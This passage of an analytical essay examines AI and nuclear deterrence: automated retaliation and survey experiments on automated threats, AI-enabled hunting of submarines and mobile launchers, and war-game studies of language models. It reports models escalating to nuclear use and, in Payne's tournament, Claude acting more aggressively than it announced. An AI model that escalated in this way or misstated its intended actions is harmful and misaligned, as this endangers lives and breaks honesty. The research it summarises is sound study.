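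The argument for automatic retaliation is strongest for a state whose leaders and weapons an opponent could destroy in one attack. A state with missile submarines has less need of a machine. Governments also have other ways to make sure that someone can order retaliation, which carry their own risks but leave the decision to a human. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan allowed military commanders to launch in various circumstances, and British prime ministers leave sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government is destroyed.

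The benefit of automatic retaliation also has to outweigh the risk of a mistaken launch. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 10,000 a year and that an automatic system would halve it. The system would then prevent one attack every 20,000 years on average, so it would do more harm than good if it started a war by mistake more often than that. By the rule used earlier for testing a warning detector, its owners would need about 60,000 years of faultless operation to be 95 per cent confident that it was safe enough. They could test components much faster, but not how everything would work together during a nuclear attack.

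AI would make testing harder because engineers may be unable to reproduce a neural network's decision, as Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out. Perimeter's sequence of checks was simple enough for rule-based software. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use AI to study how conflicts escalate, but concludes that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

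### Threats backed by a machine

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that researchers are fixated on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats. This criticism is fair if no leader would want an AI that could launch them. However, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) warns that a leader might want one for aggression. Perimeter would have retaliated for a nuclear attack, but an automated system could also protect an invasion by threatening anyone who tried to stop it.

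Such threats are normally hard to believe, because a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state invites ruinous retaliation. Schelling compared the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that handing the launch decision to a computer has a similar effect, since a computer takes the consequences into account only if someone has programmed it to.

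Three survey experiments in Britain tested this. The first, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060, and the third, in October 2024, had 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). All of them read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. People control the launch in one version, while in the other AI will launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Each member of the public read one version, and MPs read both in random order.

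| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Willingness to cross the line | 20% strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% without automation | Support about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | 1.6 points higher, not statistically significant |

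The second public experiment removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs' answers matter most because MPs are closest to real decisions. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet they were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, or that they thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down. The first explanation requires MPs to dislike uncertainty itself, because someone who considered only the average risk would make the same choice in both cases.

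The effect on MPs was also small, since nine points is about ten of the 117 MPs. On the full seven-point scale of opposition, automation shifted the average by only 0.18, while making the threat explicit instead of vague, without automation, shifted it by 0.39. Even in the first public experiment, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing Putin's line. The results show that a leader might see some advantage in automation, but they are weak evidence that it would win a real crisis.

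The experiments also ruled out bluffing, because respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to judge this for itself, and Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that leaders may be reluctant to give up personal control. Their argument requires only that the target sees some chance that the system is on. A state could make its claim more believable by testing the system in view of others, or by announcing it publicly so that backing down would be embarrassing.

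Software makes this kind of bluff easy because outsiders can't see whether a launch program is running or has a hidden override, whereas the other driver can see a steering wheel fly out of the car. If the public respondents had thought there was only a 20 per cent chance that the system was on, and the effect shrank in proportion, automation would have added about 2.5 percentage points to the perceived chance of nuclear use instead of 12.3.

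### Orlando's objection

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, argues in the IISS strategic studies journal *Survival* (2026) that human hesitation makes deterrence safe. According to a summary by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI, he draws on the early nuclear strategists Schelling and Bernard Brodie. He interprets them as saying that deterrence needs time, communication and the ability to reconsider, all of which people provide. He cites past false alarms, including one in October 1960, when a radar in Greenland reported a Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty after its signals bounced off the rising moon.

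These false alarms are a very strong argument against automatic launch on warning and a weaker one against automatic retaliation after a nuclear explosion. The moon could have set off a machine connected to early-warning radars, like the one in the Estonian scenario, but not Perimeter as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, because Perimeter waited for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. A system that waits for an explosion could still go wrong, for example if a terrorist bomb destroyed both a city and the communications links.

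Orlando also argues that AI copes badly with new situations, citing GPT-4's inability to explain its own reasoning. That evidence is old, since GPT-4 came out in 2023 and much more capable models have followed. But no model has been trained on data from a real nuclear war, so such a war would still be a new situation for AI.

Governments cannot be sure that rivals will obey a ban on automated launch, and he concedes that this uncertainty strengthens deterrence, because an attacker who suspects that retaliation would be automatic is less likely to attack. He compares this to the "madman theory", in which a leader gains by seeming irrational enough to carry out a ruinous threat. According to RTVI, he nevertheless concludes that letting AI make launch decisions would bring nuclear powers no security benefit.

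The two positions are compatible if a state benefits from opponents suspecting it has an automatic retaliation system, while the danger comes from actually having one. A state that opponents already suspect gains little by building the system and risks a mistaken launch. But the same suspicion could help an invader as well as a defender. It also weakens, because an opponent who has called one bluff may not believe the next claim, even if it is true.

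## AI and the survival of nuclear forces

Nuclear powers have mainly guarded against losing every weapon in a single attack by hardening and hiding their forces, though fear of such a loss also makes automatic retaliation tempting. Some missiles sit in concrete silos that only a very close explosion can destroy. Others move on trucks or submarines so that an attacker does not know where to aim. AI could make hiding less effective by finding these mobile weapons. Fear of this could also lead governments to take dangerous precautions, even if AI never finds the weapons.

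### The argument for a disarming strike

The argument is older than the current generation of AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press claimed that technology was undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. In the abstract of a talk with the same title, Lieber attributes this to much more accurate weapons, which threaten silos, and better remote sensing, which threatens anything that relies on concealment. Lieber and Press wanted the United States to strengthen its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

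Gottemoeller (2021) agrees that sensors and big data analysis may expose mobile missiles and submarines. Secure forces have allowed Britain and France to keep far fewer weapons than Russia, and she fears that losing this security would create pressure to escalate.

AI could speed up the analysis. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can review. Software could process this material as it arrives and match, for example, a faint radio signal with a radar image of the same road. However, both doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence.

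Govind Pimpale thinks AI might enable a country to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. He makes the case briefly in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) and at length in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. He imagines that in the mid-2030s either the United States or China is well ahead in AI and attacks without warning in peacetime, when bombers are at their airfields, mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. The attacker has to find only the few submarines at sea and hit everything else before the victim can respond.

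Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a reply, but missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten. Cyber attacks on the command system would delay the reply further, and interceptors would shoot down any missiles the defenders still launched. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. He thinks this might cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which would make it easier for the attacking country's leaders to consider such an attack.

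All of these technologies are known, but they are too expensive or too slow to build in the numbers required. Pimpale argues that AI would change this by automating most of the engineering. He estimates that a country with a large enough lead could be ready in two to five years.

No part of the plan has to work perfectly, because each leaves less for the next to do. This makes the argument stronger than any single claim about submarines or interceptors, but much of it is still projection. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors against long-range missiles today and envisions about 100,000 in orbit. He also assumes peacetime, which is a weakness because leaders are most likely to consider a first strike during a crisis, when the other side will probably have sent its launchers and submarines out of their bases.

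### A hundred launchers

To see how effective a disarming strike would have to be, suppose that a state has 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each, and that the attacker's chance of destroying any one launcher does not depend on whether it destroys the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that at least one survives | Launchers needed for 10 to survive on average |
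|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | over 99.99% | 100 |
| 95% | 5 | 99.4% | 200 |
| 99% | 1 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% | 10,000 |

Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, an attacker would probably lose a city. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all of them, it would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each.

A disarming attack is easier if it combines several methods. Suppose a strike destroys 90 of 100 launchers, a cyber attack keeps launch orders from half of the remaining ten, and interceptors stop four-fifths of the missiles from the rest. One warhead then arrives on average, the same as if a strike alone had destroyed 99 launchers. On paper, existing interceptors would be enough for this. Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of a hit, so two shots would stop a missile about 80 per cent of the time, and five missiles would need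 only ten shots. But if each missile also released nine convincing decoys, there would be 50 objects for 44 interceptors, and more than half of the warheads would get through on average.

In these figures, each launcher's chance of destruction is independent of the others', but a real attacker might depend on one tracking system for all of them. Suppose that system works perfectly unless the defender has found a way to blind it, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it has. Each launcher still faces a 99 per cent chance of destruction, and the average number of survivors is still one. But the chance that at least one survives falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent, because either all 100 survive or none do.

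The shared weakness makes complete success much more likely and failure much worse. A reckless leader might prefer this gamble, but nobody could verify the 1 per cent chance of failure, because the attacker cannot rehearse against the real launchers and the other side will keep any trick secret. An attacker who believes the risk of full retaliation is 1 per cent could be facing a risk of 20 per cent.

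The defender's launchers can also share a weakness. Dispersing the launchers protects none of them if all 100 crews receive their movement orders over one radio network that the attacker is reading.

People also disagree about how much of an arsenal a strike must destroy to be worthwhile. Winter-Levy reports that most academic specialists think destroying 90 per cent is pointless because the remaining weapons would still be devastating, while supporters of damage limitation see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Better software cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on what a government is prepared to lose.

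### Looking for submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen for them. Low-frequency sound travels a long way underwater, but the ocean distorts it, and a modern submarine makes very little noise compared with its surroundings. Nuclear-powered submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has heard the other.

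Winter-Levy outlines how AI might help find submarines. It could combine data from sonar, magnetic detectors that sense a steel hull, and satellite radar that might pick up the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Underwater drones could fill some of the gaps in coverage. He doubts that this would work, partly because most drones cannot stay out for long or communicate far without being detected.

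In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) expects better sensors to protect missile submarines more than they threaten them over the next 20 years. American submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres, so an opponent fails to detect them. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and have to set out from ports near American allies. Their navies therefore keep them close to home in bastions, which are waters defended by aircraft, mines and attack submarines. New sensors are easier to install and maintain in a state's own coastal waters than across a distant ocean, so the state that controls a bastion is likely to benefit from them first.

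AI also cannot remove the trade-off in signal processing that a detector set to raise fewer false alarms will miss more submarines. Suppose ten submarines are hiding in 40 million square kilometres of ocean, which a search system divides into 400,000 squares, each ten kilometres across. If the system detects nine of the ten and wrongly reports a submarine in only 1 empty square in 10,000, a single search produces nine real contacts and about 40 false ones. The missed submarine could carry 200 warheads by Winter-Levy's highest figure, though most carry far fewer.

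The forecast that missile submarines will survive is strongest for the American fleet. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. Russian and Chinese submarines are less certain to survive, since their safety depends on defending the bastions, the protected waters where they patrol, as well as on staying hidden. But the United States also has fewer attack submarines to send there, with 50 in total by late 2022, compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985.

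Concealment has failed before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy sometimes tracked Soviet submarines well, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Winter-Levy thinks the US advantage was real but never enough for a disarming strike.

Recent public experiments with AI are much more modest. *Vessel Detection and Localization Using Distributed Acoustic Sensing* (2025) describes a field test that used a fibre-optic cable on the seabed as a line of microphones. The researchers trained software to tell whether a vessel was within a set distance of the cable and to estimate its distance. The software performed well in real conditions, but its purpose was to protect the cable. The researchers hope to add a vessel's speed, size and type, partly by using more of the data that ships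 broadcast about themselves. A missile submarine on patrol broadcasts nothing and is built to be very quiet. The test shows that a cable can detect passing ships, but not that it can track a submarine, let alone all of them.

### Hunting launchers on the road

Mobile launchers are easier to see than submarines because satellites can photograph them. States also parade them, which gives an opponent pictures for training recognition software. Winter-Levy considers this kind of pattern recognition largely proven and thinks it could shrink the area an attacker has to search, perhaps by orders of magnitude. No state has publicly shown that it can follow every launcher at once while the crews are trying to hide.

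Even after a launcher is found, it can drive away before the weapon arrives. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) uses a RAND model to calculate how many warheads it would take to cover the places a launcher could have reached. With an American Trident missile on a ten-minute flight, it would take three of the larger warheads or five of the smaller ones for each launcher. With nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby, it would take only one or two. If the flight took just a few minutes, conventional weapons might be enough, and a threat to use those is much easier to believe.

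Flight time matters because a launcher that can drive in any direction could be anywhere in a circle whose area grows with the square of the time since it was last seen. Cutting the flight time from ten minutes to two shrinks the circle by a factor of 25, though the effect is smaller if the launcher stays on roads. Even with excellent software, an attacker would therefore need many warheads if its weapons were far away. Moving them closer would reduce that number, but Geist and Lohn expect the arrival of such forces to cause extreme alarm, and the opportunity to strike might last only minutes. Ukraine avoided this alarm in Operation Spider Web by smuggling drones close to the airfields it attacked, though its targets were parked aircraft rather than mobile launchers.

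Continuous tracking is also difficult. If a satellite network checks on a launcher every ten minutes and has a 99 per cent chance of recognising it each time, the chance of following it for a whole day without a break is only about 24 per cent. With a 99.9 per cent chance of recognition, that rises to 87 per cent for one launcher, but the chance of following 100 launchers all day without losing any is less than one in a million. Software may find a lost launcher again, but the attacker has to know where all of them are at the same moment.

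According to *Hide and Seek*, an MIT thesis on radar satellites, tracking mobile launchers would take a network of 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and cheap countermeasures could still defeat it. Pimpale argues that AI will make satellites far cheaper. That may be right, but the countermeasures could still work against cheaper satellites.

In the Chinese analysis *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American radar system could track China's DF-31 missiles persistently, but thought their survival was still not guaranteed because the United States had so many warheads. An attacker with a large arsenal can make up for poor tracking by bombarding the areas where launchers might be. AI would help the attacker choose those areas, even if no launcher were located exactly.

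### Decoys and deception

Many ways of hiding a launcher need little technology. Crews can park launchers under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting, and move them in short bursts at night. Armies can build decoy vehicles that look and behave like launchers. In a war, they could also attack the satellites, though this would be provocative.

Decoys protect launchers partly by making an attacker use more warheads. An attacker that assigns three warheads to each launcher needs 300 to target 100 launchers. If the owner adds 400 decoys that the attacker cannot distinguish from real launchers, the attacker needs 1,500. That is almost all of the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States before it expired in February 2026, and the attacker would also have to hit silos, airfields and ports.

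Recognition software could pick out many of the decoys, but an attacker that relied on it would take a new risk of missing real launchers. If the software classed 2 per cent of the 100 real launchers as decoys, the attacker would leave two untouched.

Experts at RAND workshops in 2017 disagreed about whether deception could protect nuclear forces from AI. One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could let a state track and target an opponent's retaliatory forces. Another group included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that another cannot distinguish from real examples. This group thought that most machine learning could be fooled, so states could hide their launchers from it. Geist and Lohn add that such tricks can work without access to the opponent's system. This helps the state that owns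 the launchers, but that state could not be sure a trick would work against a secret system until an attack came.

Edward Geist later developed the case for deception in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). In a review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated forgeries with false radio signals and radar deception. Geist argues that the problem of reasoning under uncertainty makes total battlefield awareness unreachable. Herbert Lin titled his review of the book *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025). Winter-Levy mentions Geist's argument that some of these problems may be impossible to compute even for extremely advanced AI, but is not sure he would go that far.

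Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, by contrast, have argued that a rival's approach to superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Part of the disagreement is about timing. Deception works well if both sides improve at a similar rate, but a state with a sudden, large lead might identify its opponent's decoys before the opponent could replace them.

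AI can also help the owner of the weapons. It could search satellite images of its own launchers to learn which hiding places fail, or vary their routes so that an opponent finds no pattern. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, accept that persistent surveillance could weaken deterrence, but note that the same technologies might provide more robust communications, attack warning and navigation.

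Deception can make a crisis more dangerous because it hides a country's restraint as well as its missiles. An opponent who sees 500 vehicles leave their garrisons cannot tell that only 100 carry missiles, and may think the whole force is preparing to fire. Geist thinks AI could have a huge effect on stability even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable.

### Fear of a strike that might not work

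Geist and Lohn argue that an opponent's beliefs about a tracking system matter most. The system is destabilizing as soon as the other side thinks it might work. They suggest that a system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that works, because its owner may be tempted to rely on it while the other side cannot tell how much of its own arsenal would survive.

Geist and Lohn see signs of this in Russia. In 2015 Russian television showed a design for Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with an enormous warhead, now called Poseidon. They interpret it as a response to American counterforce weapons and missile defences. Russia also invested in Sarmat, a large silo-based missile with several warheads, a type it had once planned to give up. Geist and Lohn attribute this decision to anxiety about whether mobile missiles would survive. Silo-based missiles add to the pressure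 to launch on warning. Russian leaders may have had other motives, but if Geist and Lohn are right, this anxiety affected Russia's arsenal before anyone had shown that AI could find its launchers.

A capability meant for one opponent can also alarm another. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warns that the effort to find mobile missiles is extending to nuclear forces. The United States wants to track the launchers of minor nuclear powers such as North Korea, but Russia and China fear that the same technology could eventually threaten them.

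A small change in a state's estimate of its losses can justify a large increase in its arsenal. In the earlier table, a state that wants ten launchers to survive needs 100 if it thinks the attacker will destroy 90 per cent of them, 200 if it thinks 95 per cent, and 1,000 if it thinks 99 per cent. The rival sees only the new launchers, which could also be used in a first strike, and may build more of its own. Decoys would be cheaper and less threatening, but a government that doubts its decoys will work may build both decoys and launchers.

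Some precautions raise the risk of an accident. Winter-Levy mentions driving launchers faster, using the radio less, and giving lower-level commanders authority to launch in case an opponent disrupts the command system. Horowitz (2026) similarly argues that nuclear states seem less likely to use AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed the more confident they are in their second strike. Even a tracking system that never worked could therefore lead a frightened opponent to automate its retaliation.

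A larger arsenal is a more likely result than early use, for the reasons Kroenig and Massa give against "use it or lose it". The pressure to fire first would be greatest in a crisis, particularly if the other side had moved weapons close to its launchers. Workshop participants at RAND thought the risk would be highest just after AI made something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings would be most common. They expected the danger to decline as systems became more reliable or people learned the systems' limits.

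How long such a period lasts depends on whether AI improves faster than the threatened state can adapt. An opponent can see new satellites, seabed sensors and interceptors being built, and can start work on countermeasures before construction is finished. Better analysis of existing data may leave no outward sign. A state with this advantage has the same commitment problem as one with a hidden cyber weapon, since an opponent that learns of it will move its launchers or change how it hides them.

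The state with the advantage might still not act on it. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept without question an AI system's claim to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon, let alone order an attack that nobody could test in advance. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did, and never used them against it.

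## How language models behave in simulated crises

If a president doubted an AI system's claim to have found every enemy missile, the president's staff might ask a language model what to advise. The Pentagon tested five language models for military planning in 2023. Researchers have since studied what models recommend by having them play national leaders in invented crises. In some of these games, models used nuclear weapons in most matches, but in other tests one of the same models almost never did.

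### Eight nations and fourteen days

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran an early experiment that others have since built on. One language model made the decisions for eight fictional nations over 14 simulated days. Each day it wrote private reasoning for each nation, then chose from 27 actions ranging from sending a message to launching a nuclear strike. Another model described the consequences. Each game began with either calm, an invasion, or a cyberattack by one nation on another. The prompts did not mention a simulation and told the models that their actions would have real consequences.

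All five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in some form, often suddenly and unpredictably. Most did so even when the game opened calmly. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained on human ratings of its answers to follow instructions and avoid harm, escalated the most. All of these models date from 2023. No people played the same game, so the results cannot show whether human players would have been calmer.

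In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models handled the same simulated crisis. In the scenario, an American carrier group meets a large group of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and the players advise the president on when to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the players plan a response. They had 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear.

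GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the teams of human experts did. GPT-4 matched the teams on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models were less like the experts. The results on aggression were mixed, although *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites this experiment as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people. In the opening move, the models were more likely than the experts to order crews to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the new weapon do the targeting. After the misfire, the differences showed no clear pattern.

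The models were poor at imitating a group of people. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. When the models wrote out discussions, the players almost always agreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Real crisis meetings are useful partly because someone may object. Instructions from the president did not reliably restrain the models. Adding a list of priorities that included avoiding escalation made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often, perhaps because protecting American lives came first on the list.

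### A nuclear tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set newer models against each other in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of themselves, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. They clashed over issues such as mineral deposits, a disputed territory or the loyalty of allies.

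Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one. Both sides moved simultaneously. The 30 possible actions, adapted from Kahn's ladder, ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and population centres. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers that ranked them.

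Payne measured deception by comparing what the models announced with what they did. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. When it took an action from the middle of the escalation ladder, anything from a demonstration explosion to a limited nuclear strike, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt to it.

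The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached four nuclear thresholds.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Signalling starts with an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Tactical use starts with a strike on a military target.

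### What the 95 per cent means

Press reports of the study centred on a figure of 95 per cent. Payne uses it both for the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling and for the share in which at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical use, each 20 games out of 21. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the figure for signalling in its headline but quotes Payne giving it for use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* report use.

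Payne's appendix shows that the figure for nuclear use counts every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, including two that are only threats, one to destroy cities and the other a final warning. A model that made such a threat but fired nothing would therefore count as having used nuclear weapons. Payne mentions three occasions when a side threatened a strategic attack before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in three separate games and nobody fired later, the true figure would still be very high, at 17 games out of 21, or 81 per cent.

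Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more routine than it was. The models made about 650 choices in the tournament. The appendix, which omits the last turn of each game, lists 28 choices at or above the threshold for tactical nuclear use. Even if both sides had reached that threshold in the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11 per cent of all choices.

### Deadlines, concessions and accidents

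GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it had a deadline. It played cautiously without one and lost all four of its matches against the other models, but it won six of the eight games that had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in all eight games with a deadline and in only one of the four without. If deadlines made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about 1 time in 55. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat" and ordered a tactical nuclear strike.

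The deadline may not have been the only cause, because some of the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes. In one, the models were told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would isolate that effect.

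Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the game's rules partly explain it. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a concession usually lost territory. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. Under these rules, a player would have gained nothing from a bargain like the one that helped end the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

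The game also simulated accidents. When a model took a nuclear-level action, even a signal, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with an action up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the tournament happened this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

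A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises Payne for including accidents in his totals. The objection is fair for GPT-5.2's 14 per cent figure for all-out war, since the model never chose all-out war. Accidents may also have raised the figures for tactical use, because a limited strike is one step up from a nuclear threat.

No model told its opponent that any of the 46 accidents was unintended, although the models were prompted to consider doing so. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. A government would face the same problem if its AI agent exceeded its orders, but unlike the models in these simulations, it might not know immediately that the action was unintended.

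### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of long games. Of its 151 scenarios, 76 were about escalation and the rest were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models had to recommend a course of action to a real country, such as India or France. In the escalation scenarios, they could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Each model answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 responses in total.

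No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, and the share of answers that recommended either threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model's recommendation was nuclear in some runs and non-nuclear in others.

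The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, since the models sometimes cited commitments such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But the ranking of countries may not be reliable. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that an earlier benchmark found models most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain, although that benchmark used different models and measured escalation in general.

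GPT-5.2 was tested in both the benchmark and Payne's tournament. The results differ partly because a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using them at each of 16 decisions would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of games. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in 64 per cent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the opponent's provocations, the scoring and the deadlines.

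### Asking in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether the language of a prompt affects a model's choice. Nine models advised a country with nuclear weapons on the last move of a contest with a country that had none. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory with no possibility of retaliation. Depending on the version, the model's side was losing, level or already winning. Touchent ran every version 30 times for each model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

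| Model | Position | Launched in English | Launched in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Losing | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Level | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Winning | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Losing | 90% | 43% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Winning | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | Winning | 100% | 97% |

Switching from English to another language does not always make a model more cautious. Japanese had little effect on five of the nine models, most of which launched almost every time in any language. French reduced Claude Sonnet's launch rate to zero when its side was winning but raised Gemini Pro's to 100 per cent.

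The language a model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. When its side was winning and the prompt was in English, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs if told to reason in English and 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning more often mentioned moral consequences and human lives, neither of which the prompt mentioned. Touchent suggests this reflects how Japanese texts discuss nuclear weapons, which is plausible but untested. None of the models mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

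GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version, although it almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. Touchent's prompt described the country's leaders as expecting to win and presented the decision as a move in a board game. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single launch rate without a description of the task.

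### From the game to the world

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data about the models but little evidence of how people would behave in a crisis. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and far less is about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts do not become training data.

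The games also leave out much of what restrains real leaders. Payne's prompts mention allies, the media and the danger of a coup, but no cabinet, parliament or general could object to an order. A single model played each country and won by gaining territory.

The fictional setting could make models more or less aggressive. Models may be more aggressive when a scenario clearly can't hurt anyone, and Touchent found that some would discuss a nuclear strike only as part of a game. But Rivera and colleagues told their models that the consequences were real, and the models still escalated. The models may still have treated the scenario as fictional, because the countries were named after colours.

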